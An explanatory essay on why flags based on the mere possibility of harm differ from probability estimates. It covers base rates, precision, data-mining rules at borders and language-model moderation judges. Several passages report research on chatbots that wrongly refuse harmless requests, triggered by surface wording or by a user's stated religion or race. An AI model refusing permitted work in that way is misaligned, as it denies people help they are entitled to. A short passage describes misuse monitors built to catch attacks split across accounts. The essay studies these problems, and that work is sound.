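# Acting on possibilities rather than probabilities in AI risk-flagging systems

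## What is the difference between flagging a possibility and flagging a probability?

Border agencies, social media platforms and AI companies use automated systems to screen people, posts, accounts and conversations for signs of danger. When a system finds such a sign, it produces a flag, which is a mark that a person, account, message or event may be a threat and needs a response. Responses range from showing a helpline number on a screen to a ban, an interrogation at an airport or a visit from the police.

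Some flags rest on an estimate of how likely a harm is, while others rest only on someone being able to imagine it. Security scholars wrote about this difference before today's chatbots existed. *The Politics of Possibility* (Amoore, 2013) describes a politics that responds to uncertain futures "as possibilities, however improbable they may be", and *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (Furedi, 2009) criticises this approach in counter-terrorism.

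### Three claims about one message

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun, according to the arrest report described in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026). Someone reading those messages might conclude that she could carry out a shooting, that she is more likely to do so than most people, or that the chance is a specific figure, such as 2% within a year. In ordinary speech, "she might do it" can mean any of the three, so it is easy to start with one and act on another.

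She could attack, but so could nearly every adult who can get a weapon and find the building. We can't use a claim that is true of almost everyone to tell people apart, however alarming it sounds when made about one person.

*Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) illustrates the difference between possibility and probability with the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a number is how easily Hans can eat that many eggs, and its probability is how likely he is to do so. He can easily eat one, two, three or four eggs, so each of those numbers has the full possibility of 1. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so eating four eggs is fully possible even though Hans never does it.

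Probabilities and possibilities also combine differently. The probabilities of all the outcomes must total 1, so raising one means lowering another. In Zadeh's theory, the possibility that either of two outcomes occurs is the larger of their two possibilities. An analyst can therefore keep listing conceivable attacks, and rate each one fully possible, without lowering the possibility that nothing will happen. (Zadeh's possibility comes in degrees, unlike the bare "it is possible that" of modal logic, which distinguishes even less between outcomes.) An impossible event is also improbable, but a possible event need not be probable. A judgement of possibility is therefore useful for little beyond clearing cases where the threatened event is impossible, such as a user's threat to drop the moon on a courthouse.

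Evidence can bear on the claim that the writer is more likely to attack than most people. For *Threats to kill* (2007), Warren, Mullen and colleagues traced the records of 613 people convicted of threats to kill in the Australian state of Victoria over the ten years after their convictions. Nineteen of them, or 3%, committed a homicide, which Warren and colleagues put at over 100 times the rate expected by chance, and 44% were later convicted of some form of violence. But the records show no killing by the other 97%, and only five of the 613 killed the person they had threatened. "A hundred times more likely" and "very unlikely" are both fair descriptions of this group, because the rate expected by chance was only around 3 in 10,000.

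It is unclear how far these rates apply to chatbot conversations. In Victoria, the offence requires that the threat frighten its victim, and every case in the sample had led to a complaint, a charge and a conviction. The woman in Florida later said, according to the sheriff, that she uses AI like a "diary".

A threat doesn't always raise the odds, either. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of people who send disturbing letters to politicians, celebrities and royalty. Violence against public figures is so rare that these studies mostly count attempts to get near the target. In several studies, covering members of the US Congress and the British and Dutch royal families, letter-writers who made threats were *less* likely to approach than those who made none. In the paper's own sample of 126 cases, certain threats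 were associated with later approach among writers driven by a grievance, but there was no such link among those who wanted a relationship or across all motives combined. These results don't contradict those from Victoria, because they compare people who made threats with other people who write alarming letters, who are already an unusual group. But a claim that someone is "likelier than most" to act needs to specify the comparison group.

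A stated probability must also specify an event, a period and a group of people. *No Idle Threat* (2019) examined 236 people in Australia's civil psychiatric system whose threats had led to incident reports, and 55% of the threats resulted in violence. *Adolescent Threats and Violence* describes a survey of 3,756 high school students in which 12% had experienced a threat in the past 30 days and 1% reported that the person carried it out. If both figures are shares of all the students, about one threatened student in twelve saw the threat carried out. Together with the five in 613 from Victoria, these results span a very wide range. They differ partly because the studies counted different outcomes, and a homicide is much rarer than a punch. They also differ because of who made the threats and how they came to the researchers' notice. An automated system usually has to rely on the words of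 the threat, which reveal very little of this information.

### From input to action

In most flagging systems, a classifier (a model that assigns an input to a category, such as harmful or harmless) gives each input a score, and the system raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. A person may then review the case, and a person or an automated system acts on it. The input can span several messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company looks for signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot, and in May 2026 OpenAI added that signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk.

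In the Florida case, investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Constantin's account includes no estimate, at any step, of how likely an attack was.

A possibility can be mistaken for a probability at several points, and the earliest is the label that a classifier learns to apply. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show "possible signs" of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of "potential" suicidal planning or intent. As this careful wording indicates, OpenAI is counting possibilities. Suppose a classifier trained on labels like these gives a conversation a score of 0.95. At best, that means a 95% chance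 that a trained reader would find possible signs in it. The chance that the user is in an emergency is a different number, probably much lower, and can't be estimated from the score without finding out what happened to users who scored the same.

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it can be read as one only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be real. The system then flags cases that score above a threshold. If it passes on the flag without the score, the next person can't tell a case that barely crossed the threshold from one that scored far above it.

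Human review can correct all this if the reviewer asks a question that separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The answer to "Could this be real?" is yes for almost anything that isn't absurd. Severity is also a poor guide to likelihood, because it measures how bad the act would be if it happened, and a shooting at a sheriff's office is equally severe in a joke and in a plan. Severity is, however, a good reason to look at a case sooner. James and colleagues quote a rule from the literature on stalking that threats "should be regarded as promises" until proved otherwise. This seems sensible advice for someone deciding whether to look further, but it includes no estimate of how often people carry out their threats.

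The question may have changed entirely by the time someone acts on a flag. Prosecutors in Florida charged the woman under a state law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The threat itself is the offence, so prosecutors do not need to estimate how likely she was to carry it out. The flag correctly identified threatening words if she wrote them, but nobody can tell whether it was correct as a flag of a coming attack, and the arrest has removed the most direct way of finding out.

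### The four outcomes of a flag

Measuring how often flags are right therefore starts with deciding what counts as a real threat. Once that is decided and someone has determined whether each case is a real threat, every case falls into one of four groups. The table uses invented figures for a system that screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
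|---|---|---|
| True positive | A real threat that the system flags | 80 |
| False negative | A real threat that the system does not flag | 20 |
| False positive | A harmless case that the system flags | 999 |
| True negative | A harmless case that the system does not flag | 98,901 |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are real threats | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | Share of real threats that the system flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
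| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the system flags | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real threats | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% |

People often confuse the last two rows. In this example, about 93 flags in 100 are wrong, although a false-positive rate of 1% might suggest that only 1 in 100 is. The rate is the share of harmless messages that the system flags, and there are so many harmless messages that 1% of them far outnumber the real threats. Someone the system has flagged, or an officer deciding what to do about it, needs to know the precision. Laboratory tests on prepared examples measure recall and the false-positive rate, which can't replace it.

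Overall accuracy is misleading here. The system in the table classifies 98,981 of the 100,000 messages correctly, or 99.0%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

### Bayes' rule and the base-rate fallacy

The route from the laboratory figures to the precision is Bayes' rule. Write T for "this case is a real threat" and F for "the system flags this case". Precision is the probability of T given F, and by the definition of a conditional probability

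P(T | F) = P(T and F) / P(F).

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both real and flagged. That equals the share that are real multiplied by the share of real ones that the system flags, or P(T) × P(F | T), which is base rate times recall. The denominator is the share of all cases that the system flags. Every flagged case is either real or harmless, so the denominator is the numerator again plus the flagged harmless cases, P(not T) × P(F | not T). In words:

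precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

With the figures from the table this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%, as before. Dividing the chance that a flag is right by the chance that it is wrong gives a form that is easier to think with:

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (recall / false-positive rate).

The ratio at the end measures how strong the flag is as evidence. In the table it is 80, so a flag multiplies the odds of a real threat by 80, from 1:999 to 80:999. The claim that the writer *could* attack is much weaker evidence. It is true of practically everyone, attacker or not, so if it were used as a flag, its recall and false-positive rate would both be about 1. Their ratio would also be about 1, which would leave the odds almost unchanged.

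Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces the rule with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate on both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because among a million people the test would pick out 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy. Most people guess far higher, and Axelsson admits the answer surprised him too. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a case by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is.

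The fallacy also works in the other direction, when someone assumes that a precision measured in one population will hold in another. Warren and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which people convicted of making threats would go on to commit violence. It had a recall of 67%, a false-positive rate of 29% and a respectable precision of 64%, but the base rate was high, since 44% of the group became violent. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to about 0.2% in a population where one person in 1,000 is dangerous.

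### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson studied software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day (log entries of what a user or program did). He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate of intrusion records is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

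If the detector has perfect recall, it flags all 20 harmful records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless records, so its precision is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. A precision of 67% requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which means flagging about ten harmless records along with the 20 harmful ones. A precision of 90% requires a rate of roughly 1 in 450,000.

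Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed detections, limit what such a system can do. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Recall can't go above 1, so if a detector already catches 70% of intrusions, better recall can raise the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of at most about 1.4. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, moving from 70% recall to perfect recall raises precision from 58% to 67%. Lowering the false-positive rate can improve the odds without such a limit, because the rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred and then fall again.

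It is hard to lower the false-positive rate without losing detections. Raising a given detector's threshold lowers both its false-positive rate and its recall, while a detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1. When Axelsson compared published tests with his requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so somewhere between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would have been genuine. A few came close to the target, mostly ones that looked for the known signatures of particular attacks. These detectors date from the 1990s, so the results don't show how well present-day classifiers perform, but the same arithmetic still applies.

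The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms. An installation like this one has a single security officer, who probably has other duties, and Axelsson thought that a run of false alarms would soon lead the officer to ignore all of them. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this. He relied on research on the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If that is right, false alarms lead to missed detections, because nobody checks the genuine alarm. Axelsson also repeats an old piece of security lore, that the time to tackle an alarm system is during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

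Axelsson acknowledges that his base rate is an assumption. If intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach a precision of about 17%, so five alarms in six would still be false. The base rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users in a week but 0.01% of messages, so the base rate is seven times as high when counting users. Anyone quoting a precision for such a system should say whether it refers to messages, conversations or accounts.

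A flag with 2% precision is still useful. In Axelsson's example, it raises the chance that a record belongs to an intrusion nearly a thousandfold, from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in 100. The flag is very strong evidence, but the chance of an intrusion remains only 2%. OpenAI uses a disease as rare as the one Axelsson uses to explain its own monitoring, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations that matter.

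A system can follow a weak flag with a second review. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,079 flagged messages from the table using information the classifier did not have, and correctly confirms 90% of the real threats while wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless messages. About 72 real threats and 50 harmless messages remain, which raises the precision from 7.4% to 59%. The gain depends entirely on the new information. A reviewer who reads the same words and asks only whether the danger is conceivable will confirm nearly every message, and the precision will stay at about 7.4%.

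The other thing to do is keep the response mild. At a precision of 2%, 49 of every 50 people who receive the response did nothing to warrant it. If the response is a helpline number at the bottom of a screen, they lose a few seconds, and reaching the fiftieth person may well justify that. An armed visit to their homes is much harder to justify at the same precision. Whether a response between these two is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a missed case does.

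## How do weak associations become a flag?

The woman in Florida allegedly typed an explicit threat, but many flags start from facts that mean little on their own, such as who paid for a plane ticket. Software can join such facts into an association rule, a statement of the form "if X, then Y". Shops use these rules to find products people buy together. For a border agency, X might be a combination of travel details, and Y might be that the traveller is a threat.

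### Support, confidence and lift

Analysts judge a rule by three numbers. If N is the number of cases and n(X) is the number of cases with X, then

support = n(X and Y) / N

confidence = n(X and Y) / n(X)

lift = confidence / (n(Y) / N).

Support is the share of all cases in which X and Y occur together. Confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y. Lift is confidence divided by the share of all cases that have Y, so a lift of 1 means that knowing X doesn't help predict Y.

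Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 travellers are threats. A particular combination of route, payment method and booking time matches 2,000 travellers, two of whom are threats. The rule "if this pattern, then threat" has a support of 2 in 1,000,000 and a confidence of 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%. The base rate is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, so the lift is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100.

A traveller with the pattern is therefore 100 times as likely to be a threat as the average traveller. But 1,998 of the 2,000 travellers with the pattern (99.9%) are harmless, and eight of the ten threats don't fit it. The rule's confidence, which is its precision if an agency uses it as a flag, is only 0.1%. The lift would have to exceed 50,000 before a traveller with the pattern was more likely than not to be a threat.

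The rule is still useful. An agency that picked travellers at random would have to check about 200,000 of them to find two threats. With the rule, it would have to check only 2,000.

### Amoore's data derivative

*Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011) describes such rules in e-Borders, a British programme that gave risk scores to travellers entering and leaving the country. An "offline team" of mathematicians and software designers worked out the rules with immigration, customs and counter-terrorism officers, and border guards then saw a flag on a screen. In one of Amoore's examples, the combination of past travel to Pakistan, a stay of over three months and a flight that someone else paid for might lead to detention. In another, two tickets bought on one credit card for seats that are not together might lead to questions.

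The e-Borders programme used officers' experience in its rules, trying to automate their intuition. An official on the programme told Amoore about a customs officer who could scan pages of bookings and see that an odd journey between sea ports, paid for in cash, was normal for a contract seaman going home.

Amoore calls the resulting flag a "data derivative". Traders can buy and sell a financial derivative without owning the asset behind it, and a flag can likewise move from system to system without the facts behind it. It describes "what can be imagined and inferred about who we might be" rather than who a traveller is. Amoore argues that such a flag serves its purpose whether or not the feared event ever happens, because that purpose is to let officials act under uncertainty. As a result, the guard no longer really decides anything and only reads the decision off the screen. Privacy rules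 that limit which data an agency may collect are also ineffective, because the flag and the refined rule remain after the agency has thrown the data away.

*The Politics of Possibility* extends the argument to other fields that act on possible futures, including risk consulting and commercial logistics. In the book, Amoore traces how methods for spotting casino and insurance fraud became tools of homeland security. A later article, *Security and the incalculable* (2014), argues that these rules are always political because someone has to choose which possibilities to combine, and that choice affects people.

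A statistician could redescribe much of this as ordinary inference. A forecast of a 10% chance of rain is also "indifferent" to whether it rains, in the sense that a dry day doesn't refute it. An official told Amoore that an anomaly is self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time", which a statistician would describe as a probability conditional on the day and time. And an agency that stops people on a 0.1% chance may still be using probability, but with a very low threshold because it thinks missing a threat is far worse than a wasted search.

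One of Amoore's own examples fits this description. A rule flagged people with a one-way ticket that a third party had bought less than five days before travel. It produced clusters of false positives on ski routes, because insurers buy such tickets to bring injured skiers home. The team responded by adding the flight route to the rule, which in statistical terms meant including a variable that explained the false positives. Amoore writes that false positives "can never be errors" for such a system, since the designers use them to refine the rules. But they were errors for the skiers, and the designers get less feedback about the threats they miss. A guard who searches a harmless traveller can report finding nothing, while a missed threat usually leaves no record.

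The redescription fails if nobody has estimated the probability. An agency can't apply a threshold of 0.1% without knowing whether a rule's confidence is nearer 0.1% or 0.0001%, and Amoore doesn't report how many threats any rule found. The offline team did discuss whether a "50%+ risk score" was a useful indicator at a certain time of day. If that score were a probability, at least half of the travellers who received it would have turned out to be threats of some kind. Otherwise, it only ranked people by how well they matched what officers could imagine, which is much closer to Amoore's account than to the statistician's.

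### Counting one fact twice

Most systems combine several signals. The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a threat by recall divided by the false-positive rate, and statisticians call that fraction the likelihood ratio of the signal. With two signals, A and B, the rule becomes

odds after both = odds before × P(A | T) / P(A | not T) × P(B | T and A) / P(B | not T and A).

The last fraction measures B only among people who already have A. A system can replace it with B's ordinary likelihood ratio if A and B are independent both among threats and among harmless people, meaning that B is equally common with or without A in each group. Otherwise, multiplying the ratios gives the wrong result.

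Suppose a third party buys the ticket for 40% of threats and 2% of harmless travellers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. In the population above, this signal raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose the database also has a field for "name on card differs from name of passenger", which is true in exactly the same cases. It adds no information, but a system that treats it as a separate signal multiplies by 20 again and arrives at 1 in 250. A third copy raises the figure to 7% and a fourth to 62%, although the actual chance is still about 1 in 5,000.

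Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but it is harder to notice when different facts have the same cause. For example, a skiing accident can lead to a one-way ticket, a late booking and a payment by an insurer. If each of these signals occurs independently in 50% of threats, and each occurs in 10% of harmless travellers, then each has a likelihood ratio of 5, and multiplying the three gives 125. But if 2% of harmless passengers on a ski route are injured people on their way home, slightly over 2% have all three signals, instead of the 0.1% that independence would imply. The true likelihood ratio of the combination is then about 6.

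Dependence can also make a combination stronger than its parts. Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on security technology, told the US Senate in 2007 that two people sharing a frequent-flyer number may mean nothing, but sharing one with a known terrorist suspect is a good reason to investigate (*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*).

### Too few threats and too many patterns

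The lift of 100 in the example depends on two people. If one of them had booked a day earlier and fallen outside the pattern, the lift would have been 50. A standard 95% interval for the lift, which treats the count of two as a random draw, runs from about 12 to 360, and that assumes the analyst chose the pattern before looking at the data.

Analysts usually search the data before choosing a pattern to test, which makes chance a serious problem. A meaningless pattern shared by 2,000 of the 1,000,000 travellers has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of including at least two of the ten threats. But a database with a hundred yes-or-no facts about each traveller contains 161,700 different combinations of three. If each combination picked out 2,000 travellers and none had any connection with terrorism, about 29 combinations would still include at least two threats, a lift of 100 or more. An analyst could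 probably invent a plausible story for several of these.

Patterns found in past cases need to be tested on new ones. A retailer can do this with next month's customers, but an agency looking for terrorists may wait years for enough new cases. This shortage of cases is one of two main arguments against searching for terrorists by statistical pattern in Jonas and Harper's *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). Card companies build their fraud models from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and are planned differently each time. Without patterns to learn from, an agency might resort to flagging anything unusual. Jonas and Harper think this could be worse than searching at random, since terrorists can deliberately act normally.

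Their other argument concerns false positives, and their best evidence is a list that Hank Asher made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher owned Seisint, a company that sold information about people, and he searched its data for characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. He named 1,200 people as the biggest threats, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers. In a population of 300 million, people on the list were roughly 66,000 times as likely as the average person to be hijackers, yet more than 99% of them were not. Asher also had the advantage of knowing who had carried out the attack and how.

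Jonas and Harper prefer to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The CIA already knew that two of the future 9/11 hijackers had links to al-Qaeda, and one of them was in the San Diego phone book. Another hijacker had booked his ticket with the frequent-flyer number of Mohamed Atta, a fellow hijacker. An associate of a known terrorist starts with much higher odds of being a terrorist than a random traveller does, so a moderately strong signal can be enough to justify a flag.

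One of Taipale's objections to them, in the same testimony, concerns their comparison with direct marketing, where over 90% of the people who receive a well-aimed advertisement don't respond. A retailer that raises its response rate from 2.5% to 5% has still halved its costs, and Taipale argues that any appreciable improvement helps an agency use its staff better. That is correct, but it justifies only a first check that takes little staff time.

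Taipale also addresses the scarcity of examples, arguing that although attacks are rare, the preparations for them, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, are common enough for a model to learn to recognise. An agency could train a separate model for each activity and combine their results. This helps with recognising identity theft, but the agency would still need the scarce examples of attacks to estimate what share of identity thieves are planning one. Taipale specifies that the models should be independent, which is hard to achieve because ordinary fraudsters also use false identities, front companies and odd transfers together.

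Taipale accepts the false-positive arithmetic for a single test, and gives an example in which a 99.9% accurate classifier flags about 100 harmless people for every real threat. But Taipale says real systems screen in stages, collect more data only on those who remain, and follow links from confirmed cases to find people an earlier stage missed. The later stages would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 100 to raise the example's 1-to-100 odds to even, and a link to a known suspect might provide that. Taipale cites early research in which a staged design greatly reduced false positives, but adds that real systems needed more study.

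The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both approve of following links from suspects, and Taipale wants pattern matches to lead only to further investigation, never automatically to serious consequences. Neither side offers results from a working counter-terrorism system. In written answers to the Senate, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether they were effective.

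### Language models as judges

A company can now write its policy in plain language and have a language model judge whether a text violates it. The model may output a label, a category, a score or an explanation. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, computes the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a text breaks the policy, and flags the text if that probability is above 0.5. Like other classifier scores, this probability doesn't measure how likely the writer is to hurt someone.

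Training can create associations like the e-Borders rules in such a model, even though nobody writes them down. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied why chatbots refuse harmless requests. The harmful requests used in training also contain harmless wording, and a model that learns to refuse those requests can learn to react to that wording. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the ones they accepted. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three moderation models with a simple list of banned words. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the models scored about 0.5 against the list and the third scored 0.25, so their flags overlapped considerably with those of a keyword search but went well beyond them.

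Topic alone can trigger a flag. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran Wikipedia articles on social issues through OpenAI's moderation service. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence was the reason for 81.5% of those flags. The flagged texts included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and descriptions of police dramas on television. These texts do describe violence or death, so the flag is partly right about the subject. It would be a serious error for someone later in the process to treat the flag as a sign that the writer is violent.

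Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes "he threatened to kill me" mentions a threat without making one. In 2024, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* found that even GPT-4 was very sensitive to surface wording in such cases. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested four later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each text, they asked the models separately whether its wording was offensive, whether its author favoured harm, and whether it gave usable instructions for harm.

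When judging wording, all four models made far more false positives than false negatives on the two datasets whose errors Zhang and colleagues broke down. They often flagged joking, quoted or incidental language that the criterion excluded. When judging intent, they could make the opposite error. In a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the comments whose writers favoured harm and Gemini only 25%, although both were over 90% accurate overall because such comments were rare. On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 and two of the other models flagged too much more often than too little. The models react strongly to alarming words but miss hostility expressed in mild ones, so their errors are not simply a matter of seeing bad intent everywhere.

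In one example, a user asked which piracy websites to avoid most. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, judged the intent safe but flagged the question as giving instructions for harm, though it plainly gives none. The question could be a disguised request for a list of piracy sites, but that suspicion would be a reason to doubt the intent.

The correct answers in this study came from formulas applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority judgment of five human readers matched these answers on intent 84% of the time, while pairs of readers agreed with each other 71% of the time. Some of the models' errors are therefore cases on which people would also disagree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for instance, Qwen3.5 labelled a post about the government as a threat, and its explanation described "Kill it with fire!" as incitement to violence.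 The phrase is a common internet joke, but a moderator who saw only that post might hesitate.

Where people do agree, a model can still do badly. The researchers behind *PROBE* (2026) checked a language model that judged whether AI agents had broken rules. Two of them labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on just one. The model flagged 77% of the other 207 as violations, against 20% for the humans, with 121 false positives and four false negatives. Its recall was 90% and its false-positive rate 73%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was only about 1.2. A flag from this judge was almost worthless as evidence, even though it caught nearly every violation. (The cases concerned the conduct of software, not the intentions of users, so the figures may not carry over.)

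Similar errors occur outside speech. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) found that models mistook genuine websites for fraudulent ones largely because the sites asked visitors for data, as real banks and shops do. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models that read security logs flagged much harmless activity, apparently because of odd file names or high volume. When they found a real attack, they explained it fairly accurately, so the problem was mainly false alarms.

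Good results on a small test can also mislead. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a model to find violent thoughts in users' messages. In a test of 20 messages, the model flagged all eight in which human readers had found such thoughts, but it also wrongly flagged two of the other 12. Eight of its ten flags were therefore correct, a precision of 80%. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 0.6% if only one message in 1,000 expressed violent thoughts.

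The meaning of a text can also depend on who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. No system reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A sensible explanation is therefore not proof that the model decided for that reason. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

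A stated affiliation can also change the outcome, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refused harmless tasks when the prompt named a persona. The odds of a false refusal were about 3.7 times as high for a Muslim persona as for an atheist one, 1.6 times as high for a Christian one, and nearly nine times as high for a white one. Some differences between tasks and between models were even larger. Because the paper measured refusals rather than threat flags, it shows that a persona can affect a model's caution, but it doesn't show how often affiliation leads to a false accusation.

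Many misuse monitors look beyond a single conversation, since an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that groups related sessions from different accounts and has a language model judge the whole group once it passes a threshold. Another method, which *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) attributes to Anthropic, summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. This improved the detection of harmful tasks in tests on computer-using AI agents.

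More context can clear a user as well as incriminate one, but it also makes it easier to count one fact twice. A novelist who asks about poisons in ten conversations has the same reason each time. If each summary mentions the poison but leaves out the novel, the conversations look like ten separate signals to a judge that reads only the summaries. The judge needs information about whether the later conversations added anything that a novelist would be unlikely to ask.

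## When does a small chance of great harm justify acting?

Even a system that counts its evidence correctly will often estimate the chance of a real threat at 1% or less. Whether to act on so small a chance depends on how much harm the action would do if the person is not a threat and how much it would prevent if they are.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is real. Let C be the net cost of acting on a harmless case, compared with leaving it alone, and let B be the net benefit of acting on a real one. On average, acting does more good than harm when

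p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

Doctors know this as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. With H in place of C, the two formulas are the same. Doctors' thresholds vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

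In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the same kind of threshold and pointed out that a bank can rationally refuse a card payment that is probably legitimate. In the example, refusing a fraud gains the bank $20, refusing an honest customer costs it $20, approving a fraud loses the whole payment, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a $1,000 payment instead of approving it leaves the bank $40 worse off if the payment is honest (C) and $1,020 better off if it is fraudulent (B), so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%.

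Suppose that acting on a real threat prevents 10,000 units of harm. A warning that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person is worth sending if the chance of a real threat is above about 1 in 10,000. An arrest that does 1,000 units of harm to an innocent person is worth making only if that chance is above 1 in 11.

This comparison assumes that a warning prevents as much harm as an arrest, which would make arrests unnecessary. If a warning stops only one attack in a hundred, its B is about 100 and its threshold rises to about 1 in 100. An arrest is then better than a warning when the probability is above about 9%, because its extra benefit is 9,900 and its extra cost is 999. With these figures, a probability below 1% justifies no action, one between 1% and 9% justifies a warning, and a higher one justifies an arrest if the law's standards of suspicion allow it. A single score therefore needs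 a separate threshold for each action.

The values of C and B are also open to dispute. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give extra weight to the harms of treatment, which raises the threshold. A patient bears the side effects and gets the benefit. In threat screening, the flagged person bears most of the harm from a false alarm, other people get most of the protection, and the agency or company chooses the weights.

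### The one percent doctrine and the precautionary principle

Some people argue that when a possible harm is bad enough, officials should act without waiting for an estimate of its probability. In November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney responded that even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get the bomb should count "as a certainty, in terms of our response", according to the journalist Ron Suskind, who read his account of the briefing in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

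At a probability of 1%, the formula supports any action whose benefit in a real case is more than 99 times its harm in a false one. A nuclear explosion would be so terrible that many actions meet this test, so Cheney's rule could be read as a very low threshold. But treating 1% as a certainty goes much further, because it ignores what the response does to innocent people in the 99 false cases for every real one. The doctrine also gives officials no reason to deal with a 90% threat before a 1% threat.

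Environmental policy has a similar idea, the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces it partly to cases such as asbestos, where proof of danger often came too late to prevent severe damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The Rio version would support a cheap check on weak evidence. If an agency applied the Wingspread version to flags, the flagged person would have to prove that they will never attack anyone, which nobody can do.

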